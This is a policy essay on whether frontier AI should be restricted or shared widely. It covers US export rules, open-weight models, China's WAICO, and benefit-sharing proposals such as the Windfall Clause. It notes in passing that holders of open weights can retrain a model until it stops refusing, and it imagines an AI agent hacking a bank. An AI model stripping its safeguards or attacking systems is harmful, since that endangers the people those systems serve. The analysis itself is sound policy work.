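The ceiling would probably not have affected Kenya for years, but it angered richer countries in the middle group. The rule put ten members of the European Union in the top group and the other 17, including Poland and Portugal, in the middle one. The European Commission protested that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

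Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) advised companies to prepare because it expected the concerns behind the rule to continue to motivate officials under President Trump. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the Commerce Department's export control office, had given companies 120 days to comply with most of the rule. The department withdrew the rule on 13 May, two days before that period ended. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), the department said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with other countries.

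Other controls remained, and the department issued three guidance documents the same day. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* (2025) describes the result as more checks by companies to keep technology from adversaries, and more freedom to work with countries the rule would have limited. Since the ceilings never came into force, nobody knows whether they would have slowed the spread of dangerous AI or pushed the middle group towards Chinese suppliers.

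### From rationing to promotion

The department promised a "bold, inclusive strategy" in place of the rule. In July 2025 President Trump ordered it to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose complete packages, from chips and data centres to models, security measures and applications for uses such as farming or health care. The government supports those it selects, for instance with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The order's stated aims were to extend American leadership in AI and make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

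Chips sent to Kenya could have used up part of a national allowance under the Diffusion Rule, but the same shipment would count as a success under the new programme. The chips had not become any safer between January and July. The US government had stopped treating foreign access mainly as a risk to limit and started treating it mainly as a way to win markets and allies.

Emery-Xu and colleagues described this kind of pressure in 2024. Companies that want to sell a controlled technology, and the governments that support them, tend to weaken the controls over time, especially when the threat seems to recede. After the Cold War, for example, the weaker Wassenaar Arrangement replaced the strict Western system for controlling exports to communist countries.

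Someone who puts controls first might still welcome part of the programme, because a hosted American model is easier to monitor than a Chinese one that a Kenyan ministry has downloaded. But officials who measure success by exports have little reason to turn a customer away.

### Safety, advantage and power

This history supports critics' suspicion that governments use safety as a cover for national or commercial advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* may add to that suspicion because it has a third part on competitiveness, besides deterrence and non-proliferation, and favors keeping the Western world at the forefront of AI.

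Hendrycks and colleagues reply that keeping catastrophic weapons from terrorists serves every state. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped secure Russia's nuclear and chemical materials for its own protection. They want the United States to encourage China to guard AI chips for the same reason. They also choose not to demand security that could keep out a superpower, which would be odd if their main aim were to protect an American monopoly.

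That defence of their plan is fair, but it doesn't apply to every control a government might adopt in the plan's name. Controls differ in whom they bind. A ban on publishing the weights of an expert virologist model would bind American developers as well as Chinese ones. The ceiling on chips for Poland would have cost Nvidia some sales, but it put no limit on data centres in the United States.

Even controls adopted in good faith leave some actors with the capability. Five holders may be safer than 100 on numbers alone, but those five could dictate terms to everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that a monopoly would be dangerous. They oppose an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, partly because China would probably try to stop it, and they prefer several responsible states that hold one another in check. Within a country, they suggest giving each citizen a key to a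 share of its computing power, which the citizen could use or rent out. This would give people some of the leverage that workers now have when they can withhold their labour, but it would do little for people in countries without much computing power of their own.

Barnett and Scher argue that a treaty with the same obligations for every party, enforced jointly, is less likely to lead to authoritarian control than a race that one country wins. They add that power might not spread widely without controls either, since the companies with the best models could become enormously rich or help someone seize power. Both points are reasonable, but major powers have never accepted limits of this kind on such an important technology. A club of countries is more feasible, but Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that it would probably divide the world into haves and have-nots even if it compensated outsiders.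 Outsiders would also have to trust the members, which became harder after the American order of June 2026.

The division might be easier to accept if it were temporary. Hendrycks and colleagues describe non-proliferation as a way to gain time for strengthening infrastructure and stockpiling protective equipment, but that time may be short because open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. The United States can afford to use it well, while Kenya would need help, probably including some of the AI tools that the controls are meant to restrict.

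## The case for spreading AI widely as a protection

Controls may leave countries with weak defences less safe if they restrict tools those countries need. Some researchers go further and argue that wide access is itself a safeguard, and that trying to restrict AI to a few holders is either futile or dangerous.

The best-known statement of this view is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to spread through the economy much as earlier technologies did, with people still in control, and they consider catastrophe from an uncontrollable superintelligence a speculative risk. They want governments to reject non-proliferation and build resilience, a society's capacity to absorb a shock and limit the damage, through measures such as early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers,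 AI tools for people who defend software, and competition among developers, partly through open models.

Narayanan and Kapoor think non-proliferation would fail because the methods for building capable models are widely known and training keeps getting cheaper. In a follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they add that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, so controls might delay the spread of capable models by a few months at most. For a longer delay, governments would have to restrict open weights and even API access, and decide which models companies may release.

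They are right about criminals but overstate their case about governments, which chip controls can still slow. The gap is only a few months partly because companies choose to publish weights. If every leading developer stopped publishing them, criminals would probably fall further behind, but getting every developer to stop would require China's agreement.

### Defenders with the same tools

The first argument for wide access is that defenders need the same tools as attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is the fuzzer, a program that feeds malformed input to other software until something breaks. Fuzzers and similar tools, which anyone could download, have long found security holes on a scale no human could match. They became mainly defensive tools because software makers have deeper access to their own systems than intruders do. The wider history of internet security was rougher,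 and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

Whether the same thing happens with AI depends on how quickly a repair reaches users. If attackers and defenders learn of a flaw on the same day, users are exposed from the day the attack works until they install the repair. In this table, which uses invented numbers, AI speeds up both sides.

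| Target | Attack ready, without and with AI | Repair installed, without and with AI | Days exposed, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser that updates itself | Day 20, day 2 | Day 30, day 5 | 10, 3 |
| Hospital scanner that staff rarely update | Day 20, day 2 | Day 400, day 390 | 380, 388 |

AI makes the browser safer and the scanner slightly less safe, although the same model is available for both. In Epoch AI's Firefox test, the model built its attacks from repairs that had not yet reached users, which shows how much the delay matters. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk. They want public money for AI-assisted testing of these systems and rewards for people who report flaws. A free model won't help a hospital much if nobody there has time to install the updates.

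The argument is much weaker for biology. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. Testing and manufacturing took most of that time, so using AI to speed up the design would have saved little.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that information about bioweapons is already widely available online, and that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and hands-on skill. They would screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures make sense whether or not AI is involved. But they are also controls, because they keep a capability scarce by restricting materials instead of models. A single company that ships DNA without checking its customers, or a model that helps a novice correct laboratory mistakes, could undo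 much of the measures' benefit.

The example of five and 100 holders gives a rough test for both fields. If each holder is as likely as before to misuse the model, going from five to 100 makes misuse twenty times as frequent. Total harm then falls only if wide access cuts the average harm per case to less than a twentieth of what it was. That is conceivable for attacks on software that updates itself, but hard to imagine for an engineered virus, because other people can't stop an infection by owning the same model. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe because there is no record of similar events to base them on. That is a good reason to doubt the 1% yearly risk in the earlier example, but the factor of twenty would be the same at any yearly risk.

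### Many holders against domination

Supporters of wide access also want to prevent one company or government from dominating everyone else. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) reports that three providers account for roughly 88% of American businesses' use of AI through APIs. Its writer, Hrant Kostanyan, works for Reflection, a company that develops open models and would gain if businesses switched to them. Still, a single letter from the US government illustrated the danger in June 2026 by taking two leading models away from customers everywhere. The government could not have done that to a model already running on the customers' own computers.

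Narayanan and Kapoor also see technical dangers in concentration. When many applications rely on one model, a flaw in it exposes them all, much as computer worms exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If only a few companies can build the best models, only their employees have the deep access that some safety research requires.

Governments may also abuse the power to control a technology. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, wanted a guaranteed way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption code. Court rulings and policy changes undid these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan use this history to warn against permanent controls on what people may publish. Encryption favours their argument, though, because it mainly protects people. Kapoor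 and Narayanan also mention dynamite, which terrorists used so widely that Americans accepted more surveillance by the FBI.

Publishing weights doesn't by itself spread power evenly. A company with 100,000 chips can run far more copies of a published model than a university in Nairobi with eight. Kelkar (2026), in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot*, argues that the open-source software movement set out to free computer users but freed developers instead, and asks whom open-weight AI is supposed to free. The Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* points to activists, claiming that open weights are the one thing that lets them fight authoritarianism. That is surely too strong, and the secret police can download the same models. But a model that runs on a private computer does help an activist whose government monitors or blocks hosted services.

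Open weights also do not guarantee variety. If most of the world's ministries ran the same Chinese model, they would share its flaws, just as the users of one American model do now.

### Adapting early or late

A society that already lives with a technology may cope better with its dangers than one that gets it suddenly. People learn which messages to distrust, companies change their procedures and legislators find out which rules are missing. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* extends the case for resilience from catastrophes to more diffuse harms, arguing that institutions will have to react to effects nobody predicted.

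Controls can delay this learning. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a country relying on AI being scarce would be badly prepared if someone leaked a model's weights or an adversary learned to train its own. A breakthrough that made training much cheaper could end that scarcity everywhere at once.

This argument works when small harms come before large ones. Early internet worms cost billions of dollars, but companies survived and improved their defences. A society can't prepare for an engineered pandemic by living through one first. People also don't automatically learn from exposure to danger. Kapoor and Narayanan describe governments' record on resilience as underwhelming, and they admit that building resilience takes legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies. Officials are tempted to restrict a few companies instead, partly because that is easier.

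People who put controls first could agree to most of the programme. Narayanan and Kapoor sort its resilience measures into four groups and call three of them "no regret" policies, because they would help however AI develops. The fourth group includes open model releases, wide availability of AI for defence and competition among regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that these measures could make a superintelligence harder to control, if one were possible, and would pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course.

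That is a reasonable way to handle most uncertain policies, but it is harder to apply to open weights, because a government that later restricts releases can't withdraw weights that are already public.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Supporters of open models reply that secrecy also fails without warning, since thieves can steal a closed model's weights, and that a society with good defences would suffer less from such a theft. They add that a developer can give defenders the model before publishing it.

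The other reply is to judge a new release by its marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond what people can already download or look up. If a similar model is already available, publishing another one may change little. Narayanan and Kapoor note that policymakers and advisory bodies have found this comparison useful. The weakness of the comparison is that each release raises the baseline for the next. Ten releases that each increase a dangerous capability by 10% make it about 2.6 times as great, even though no single increase looks large.

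Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who holds a model's weights can retrain it until it stops refusing. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather put defences at the points an attack has to get past, such as patched software and checks on dangerous materials. They count limits on retraining among the measures that weaken resilience. A Kenyan company might also retrain a model to handle medical Swahili, so preventing retraining would block some of the most useful work along with the harmful kind.

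Downstream defences can make up for lost safeguards only where somebody has built them. A bank may check an unusual payment several times before sending it, while a rural clinic may have one computer and no security staff. For dangerous biology, the remaining barriers are mostly physical. It would be rash to remove the model's own safeguards before governments have strengthened those barriers.

### Owning a model and running it

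Many people outside the United States and China are drawn to open models because they want independence. *Openness in AI development* (Giandana Gigena, 2026), written for the digital rights group Access Now, presents openness as a path to long-term independence. It uses existing projects to show how openness can give people more agency over AI and help them build technology in the public interest.

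Mozilla gives several examples. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that gave them. Farmers in East Africa can photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone. In Kenya, UlizaLlama provides health services to pregnant women who speak Swahili, according to SpaceDaily.

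One objection is that running a model takes compute, which poor countries lack. How serious this problem is depends on the model. The cassava model needs only a phone. Moonshot's Kimi K3, by contrast, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Even at half a byte per parameter, its weights would take up 1.4 terabytes, nearly all the memory of eight 192-gigabyte chips. At tens of thousands of dollars a chip, a Kenyan ministry could probably afford one eight-chip machine, but serving millions of citizens would take many more, plus electricity and engineers. The ministry could rent chips from a foreign cloud company instead, but that company could end its access.

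Latin America's experience shows how partial this independence can be. Researchers led by the Chilean AI centre CENIA developed a regional model, Latam-GPT, for just $550,000, but they built the first version on Amazon's cloud. They plan to train later versions on a supercomputer at a university in northern Chile. Tech Policy Press' *What Does AI Sovereignty Mean for Latin America* asks who in the region will have the infrastructure to build on Latam-GPT, and predicts that people will choose the dominant models if Latam-GPT can't compete with them.

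Carolina Rossini of the University of Massachusetts argues that open weights give countries more autonomy than closed models do, but that lasting independence also requires transparency, the ability to audit models and wider access to compute. Without these, she argues in an opinion piece summarised by UMass Amherst (2026), countries would only exchange one foreign provider for another.

### China's offer

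China has made much of this case part of its foreign policy. On 17 June 2026, while G7 leaders were discussing American models for "trusted partners", Foreign Minister Wang Yi invited all countries to join a new global AI organisation. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) compares the two approaches and notes that China was also offering cheap or free models. China first proposed the organisation in July 2025, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

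A month after Wang's invitation, 29 countries, including Kenya, Brazil, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa, signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, listed 37 members by August, none of them in the G7 (*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*). In January 2025, OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in several of these countries, including China, Russia and Iran. By November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members (Yicai, 2026).

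Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, went through the agreement article by article. WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Its tasks include matching countries that need AI with suppliers, training people, coordinating technical standards and encouraging open-source development. None of the tasks he lists involves inspecting AI projects or stopping dangerous ones, and none obliges China to supply a model. Any state may apply, and a member can leave with a year's notice. Members pay annual contributions, and WAICO may also accept money from companies with the approval of its Council, where the members make decisions.

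The Council decides by consensus if it can, and otherwise by two-thirds of the members present and voting. If all 38 countries ratified, 26 would make a quorum and 18 of those could pass a decision. But the agreement enters into force after only three ratifications, and Magliveras worries that few others may follow. With three members, two could decide for the whole organisation. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily (2026), and Kazakov (2026) reported on 18 November that Russia's government had accepted it, so at most one more ratification was then needed.

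So far, China has mainly offered training and infrastructure, besides the models that Chinese companies publish anyway. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, mentions 5,000 training places for developing countries. Chen (2026) reported in *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* that Beijing was also seeking more influence over global governance. Some of the summit's guests had their own reasons to like the approach. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, said that governance should not begin with regulation, because countries first need a chance to take part in the AI economy.

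PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises a Chinese research institute's analysis, which contrasts China's open-source multilateralism with American export controls and exclusive blocs. The contrast is too simple, because American companies also publish weights and China restricts a good deal itself. China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", and those that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. In 2020 China added content-recommendation algorithms to the technologies that need an export licence, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok. Chinese companies also withhold the weights of some models, as Alibaba did in 2025 when it offered its largest model, Qwen3-Max, only as a hosted service.

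China's version of the argument also spreads power among governments more than among people. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, want end users and many competing regulators to have more control. WAICO emphasises national sovereignty, and its members include governments that would not want their critics to have uncensored AI. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese standards.

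The offer still has some value for Kenya, because if its ministries download a Chinese model, they can keep using it whatever Beijing decides. They did not have that assurance with Fable 5 in June. They also don't have it for the next model, because Moonshot could keep the weights private and nothing in WAICO's listed tasks would prevent that.

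## The case for a fair share and a voice for every country

Kenya can run the next Chinese model only if the developer publishes the weights, and it can use the next American one only if the US government allows it. Some philosophers, UN officials and campaign groups think a country's share of AI shouldn't depend on anyone's goodwill. They believe every country is entitled to some of the gains and a say in the rules, even if it has nothing to offer in return.

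One reason to share AI's benefits is that everybody bears some of its risk. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes this idea from a bargain. Many international agreements are more like purchases. Under the Nagoya Protocol, roughly speaking, users of a country's genetic resources pay for them. The difference matters when a country breaks the rules, because a supplier can withdraw benefits it offered in exchange for good behaviour but still owes the country any benefits it was due regardless. Even *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which treats sharing mainly as a way to attract signatories, acknowledges that it matters for other reasons too.

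### Grounds for a share of the gains

*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from technologies as powerful as AI. (Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would have to share the benefits.) It begins with the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons who developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and hid them from other practitioners to protect their business. More than a century passed before a Flemish surgeon published a similar design. Volvo, by contrast, let every carmaker use its three-point seat belt for free from 1959. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh use "materially" to mean that a person can actually experience the benefit. A Kenyan who may legally buy a chatbot subscription but has no internet connection has not benefited, and about two billion people worldwide are offline.

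Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give five arguments, some much stronger than others. One is based on human rights. Article 27 of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits, and where people need a technology to stay healthy or get an education, their rights may include a claim to it. But Gabriel and Kasirzadeh admit that few people need AI in this way yet, and that the claim ends once basic needs are met.

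Another argument is that people who can do enormous good at little cost to themselves ought to do it. Frontier models are expensive, so a developer could reply that the cost is not small. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh would weigh the cost against the possible gain, which they expect to be vast. Their answer works better for models that already exist, since serving one more user costs far less than a training run.

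Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also appeal to luck. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before age five as one born in a high-income country, and neither child chose where to be born. Many people would call that unfair but doubt that it gives AI companies a duty to help. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh therefore add that these companies profit from a world economy whose trade and investment rules often favour rich countries, so they have a particular reason to help repair it.

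The remaining argument is that people who contribute to a joint product should get something back. Developers train models on text from all over the world, and they depend on miners, teachers, data workers and publicly funded science. One objection is that companies already pay wages, taxes and suppliers, and that some people have contributed nothing. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that nobody can trace each contribution, so the best practical course is to spread the benefits to all. This answer justifies some return for everyone but not an equal one, since Kenyans who labelled training data, for example, would have a better claim than Kenyans who didn't.

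### The lost wage advantage

Many countries grew richer by making goods with cheap labour, and automation could close that route. Suppose the labour in a jacket costs $10 in Germany and $2 in Kenya, and that shipping and other costs of distance add $3. Production in Kenya saves $5. If machines reduce the German cost to $4, the Kenyan factory loses the order, even though its workers are as cheap and as good as before. The economists Korinek and Stiglitz, whom Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite, warn that AI could reverse the gains that developing countries have made from world trade over half a century. If automation takes jobs in rich countries first, people there may also buy fewer goods from poor countries.

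None of this is certain. AI may also make Kenyan firms more productive, and Korinek and Stiglitz stress that policy can change the outcome. It's also unclear whether a country is owed anything for losing an advantage. Countries often lose export markets to cheaper competitors, who don't compensate them. If AI is different, it is probably because the loss could hit most poor countries at once, they might have no other way to catch up, and they had no part in the decision.

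### Who takes part in the decisions

A share of the gains doesn't give a country a say over the technology, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh treat the two as distinct claims. The case for a say rests on countries' exposure to harm from AI developed elsewhere. Somebody could use a model trained in California to attack a bank in Nairobi, and poor countries are badly equipped to respond. High-income countries have 500 teams for handling computer security incidents and low-income countries have six, according to World Bank figures in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

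The best-known evidence of exclusion comes from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. The body looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN: the OECD and G20 principles, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, declarations by the Global Partnership on AI and the G7, and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. All seven G7 countries took part in every initiative, while 118 countries took part in none.

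| UN regional group | Countries in none of the seven initiatives | Countries in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 0 | 29 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 | 23 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 | 33 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 | 54 |
| Africa | 48 | 54 |

The count depends on which initiatives are included. Several belong to groups that most countries can't join, and the body left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, which were open to nearly every country. So the figure shows which countries were missing from the smaller groups where richer countries set the agenda. Kenya was not among the 118 because it had signed the Bletchley Declaration, but signing gave it no vote on which countries OpenAI serves.

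Things had changed only partly by 2026. The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place that July, and Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined a discussion on AI before, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

Exposure to a risk gives a country a reason to demand a say, but it doesn't determine how much say the country should have. With one vote per country, Barbados would have as much say as India, which has several thousand times as many people. Weighting votes by population would give India and China a large share of the vote, and weighting them by computing power would leave influence distributed much as it is now. A government's vote may also do little for citizens whom the government silences.

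### What countries and campaigners asked for in 2026

Two civil society networks from the Global South brought a list of demands to the July dialogue. The Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* argues that American and Chinese companies control more than 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity, while communities in the South supply minerals, land, energy, water and badly paid labour. The networks wanted governments to:

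- end what they call AI extractivism;
- hold companies to account for abuses along their supply chains;
- agree on rules for data that serve global equity;
- invest in publicly owned computing power for the whole world;
- apply "common but differentiated responsibilities".

The last phrase comes from climate negotiations, where it means that every country must act but richer countries, which have done more to cause the problem, must do more. Applied to AI, it could mean that the United States and China pay for safety testing in Kenya as well as at home. These were campaigners' demands and did not bind any government.

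Governments took up some of these themes on 23 November at an AI safety summit that Barbados and the UN held in Bridgetown. Its Call to Action urged governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies set up regional pools of chips to give every country a basic level of computing power.

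A shared pool of chips suits small users. A university in Nairobi may need a hundred chips for two weeks and none for the next two months, so its own cluster would sit idle most of the time, while ten universities could keep a shared one in use. But a pool in Nairobi would make Uganda dependent on Kenya, and both countries would still depend on the companies that sell the chips and the governments that license their export.

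The Bridgetown meeting produced requests rather than commitments. The organisers had not planned a negotiated outcome, though they expected some pledges. Guterres gave governments a year to develop a common framework for managing AI risks, according to his request. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, described the framework as neither a treaty nor regulation. Guterres has also proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, but he leaves office at the end of December. Neither Xinhua nor allAfrica reported that any government or company had promised a specific amount of money or number of chips.

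Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted some rights written into sales contracts. She agreed that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a model in an emergency. A small country might get such terms without waiting for a treaty, at least if several buyers insisted on them together. The switch would let Barbados stop using a model, but it wouldn't prevent an attacker abroad from using the same model against Barbados, or the supplier from withdrawing it.

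### The Windfall Clause

Donors can also ignore requests for money. To address this, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies sign a contract, before they are rich, to donate part of their profits if those profits ever become enormous relative to the world economy. Its illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets, with each higher rate applying only to the profit above its threshold. The two right-hand columns show the payment for a company whose yearly profit equals 2% of world output.

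| Profit, as a share of world output | Rate owed on that slice | Slice earned by the company | Payment, as a share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.9% | 0.009% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Above 10% | 50% | none | 0% |
| Total | | 2% | 0.209% |

The company would give away about a tenth of its profit. If world output is $120 trillion a year, a round figure for 2026, the profit would be $2.4 trillion and the payment about $251 billion. Divided equally, that is roughly $30 for each person on Earth, or $1.7 billion for Kenya. If the money went only to the poorest tenth of humanity, who live on less than $3 a day, each person would get about $300 a year, raising their income by more than a quarter.

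A leading AI developer can still be far from owing anything. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Four quarters at that revenue would total $68 billion, or 0.06% of world output. Payments start at a yearly profit of $120 billion, and the 20% rate starts at $1.2 trillion, so Anthropic would owe nothing even if it had no costs.

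Fast growth could change this, but slowly. Anthropic's quarterly revenue had risen 1,127% in a year, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). If revenue grew that much again and the company kept 15% of it as profit, Anthropic would just pass the first threshold and owe about $50 million a year. A repeat seems unlikely, since Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that growth was already slowing.

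The amount owed under the schedule also depends heavily on how many companies share the market. One company with profits of 9% of world output would owe $1.9 trillion a year. Ten companies with 0.9% each would earn the same total but together owe only $96 billion, a twentieth as much. Competition might partly compensate by lowering prices for users in Kenya, but Kenyan workers could lose their export jobs long before any single company reached the upper brackets. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this limit. They designed the clause for an unlikely future in which a few companies take a large part of the world's income, and expected other policies to deal with everything short of it.

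### Whether the promise would hold

Signing a windfall clause costs a company little while the windfall looks remote. In O'Keefe and colleagues' example, a company in 2019 has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, and would then owe $488 billion every year. Discounted at 10% a year, the promise costs it about $649 million, only 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. If the chance were 10% and the windfall ten years away, the same method would put the cost at about $170 billion, and few boards would sign. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) also models why companies might join before a clear leader emerges.

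A company that had signed the contract might try to avoid paying once it owed a lot of money. It could move profits to a subsidiary, so the contract would have to cover the whole corporate group. It could sell its best AI to a company that hadn't signed, but the sale price would count as profit. It could also keep profits low by spending everything on data centres, which would be hard to challenge because such spending is normal in the industry. Anthropic, for example, has $895 billion of computing commitments.

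Courts might not help much either. A court often awards damages for a broken contract instead of ordering the company to do what it promised. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, by a law student, therefore recommends a clause based on shares, because a judge is more likely to order a company to hand over something the other side can't buy elsewhere. Shares handed over at the start would also gain value as investors came to expect profits, so a fund could sell some to pay for clinics or chips while the company still reported losses.

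OpenAI's history illustrates both the risk and this remedy. O'Keefe and colleagues cited the company's "capped-profit" structure as a precedent because it limited investors' returns and reserved the rest for a nonprofit. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in 2025, and the nonprofit received a stake in the company instead.

Taxes are harder to avoid than donations, and an elected parliament has a better claim than a company to decide how to spend the money. But the United States would collect most of the tax on American AI companies and would probably spend it on Americans. Kenya can tax sales within its borders, but it can't tax profits booked in California. Wealthy governments could pass on some of the revenue, as they do with foreign aid, though most miss the UN's aid target. A fund that already owned shares wouldn't need donors to approve new money every year. Norway's oil fund,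 worth more than $1 trillion when O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, shows that a public body can manage wealth on that scale, though it does so for a single country.

All these devices work only if courts and governments can still make the company pay. A company earning a tenth of the world's income might bribe officials or exhaust its opponents in court. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest choosing a strong legal system in advance and giving the recipients access to any AI that would help the company in litigation, though they don't claim this would be enough.

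### Money in place of access

Sharing AI's benefits as money doesn't give anyone a model that could help design a virus, so someone who wants strict controls on models could agree to pay a dividend.

But money can buy AI only if someone is willing to sell it. During the June shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a Kenyan ministry with $1.7 billion couldn't have bought access to either model. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also think technology can sometimes do more for poor people than cash from abroad, which often comes with conditions. Mobile phones improved livelihoods, schooling and public health in low-income countries, and these gains didn't depend on government reform.

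Sharing money also doesn't change who makes the decisions. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that their clause shares out the profits from AI but leaves control of it in private hands. One of their precedents shows how little a payment can do for people without a say. The mining company Union Minière du Haut-Katanga made huge profits from uranium in the Belgian Congo during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor declined because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

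A country that relied on such payments could end up more dependent than one that bought AI services. Foreigners now pay for Kenya's exports because they want them. If AI took over the work of producing those exports and a foreign fund replaced the wages, the fund would have no commercial reason to keep paying. Money is therefore a reasonable way to compensate people for risk or lost income, but a poor substitute for being able to use AI or influence its development.

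Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, criticise the term "benefit-sharing". They argue that "sharing" may mirror dependency and that "benefits" seems to deny the extractive roots of the profits. They want countries outside the rich world to seek bargaining power, and they point to India, one of OpenAI's largest markets. That may well work for India, but it would do less for Malawi. Countries would again get what they could bargain for, which is the problem that a fair share for every country was meant to solve.

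### A right to benefit and a right to build

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh define everyone's claim to AI as a claim to its benefits, which need not come in any particular form. If a technology is dangerous, its holders may restrict it and deliver the benefits through safer tools or services. On this account, a developer may refuse to give a Kenyan laboratory a model with an expert virologist's skills, but Kenyans still have a claim to a vaccine designed by that model. Their right to life even supports the restriction, because a virus engineered with the model would kill Kenyans too.

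This answer works for a narrow skill with a clear substitute. It works less well for chips or a general model, because nobody can list in advance everything a country would have done with them. The supplier also has an incentive to exaggerate the danger and undervalue what it withholds. Under the American ceiling on chip exports, for example, Kenya would have faced a limit with no guarantee of vaccines or anything else in return. Someone other than the supplier would have to judge whether the danger was real and the substitute adequate, so a country's right to benefit is worth little unless it has some say in those decisions.

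Giving more countries a vote would not necessarily loosen controls. Countries that host no frontier developer bear part of the risk but earn little of the profit, so they have a reason to be stricter than the United States or China. At Bridgetown, participants who asked for chips also urged support for an initiative to keep frontier AI under human control. Finland, which had helped launch September's Call for Control of frontier models, also wanted the benefits shared more evenly, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

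The conflict with non-proliferation is sharper when countries claim a right to build AI. Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. If that includes frontier models, it is incompatible with any limit on who holds them, and sharing benefits such as vaccines or dividends wouldn't satisfy it. Kenya could accept a ban on training the most dangerous systems and still build models for Swahili and for its farms and clinics. It would have much less reason to accept the ban if the United States and China kept the right to train those systems.

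## Whether useful AI can be shared while dangerous capability is withheld

Kenya could renounce the most dangerous AI systems and still have AI for its farms and clinics if suppliers can separate useful capabilities from dangerous ones. Sharing and control would then be largely compatible, leaving disputes over price, timing and who decides. Otherwise, every new user of a helpful model also gets a dangerous one. Suppliers can try to decide what to withhold based on the model's overall capability, the subject of a request, who is asking, how the model's work reaches the user, or the date.

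### Holding back only the newest models

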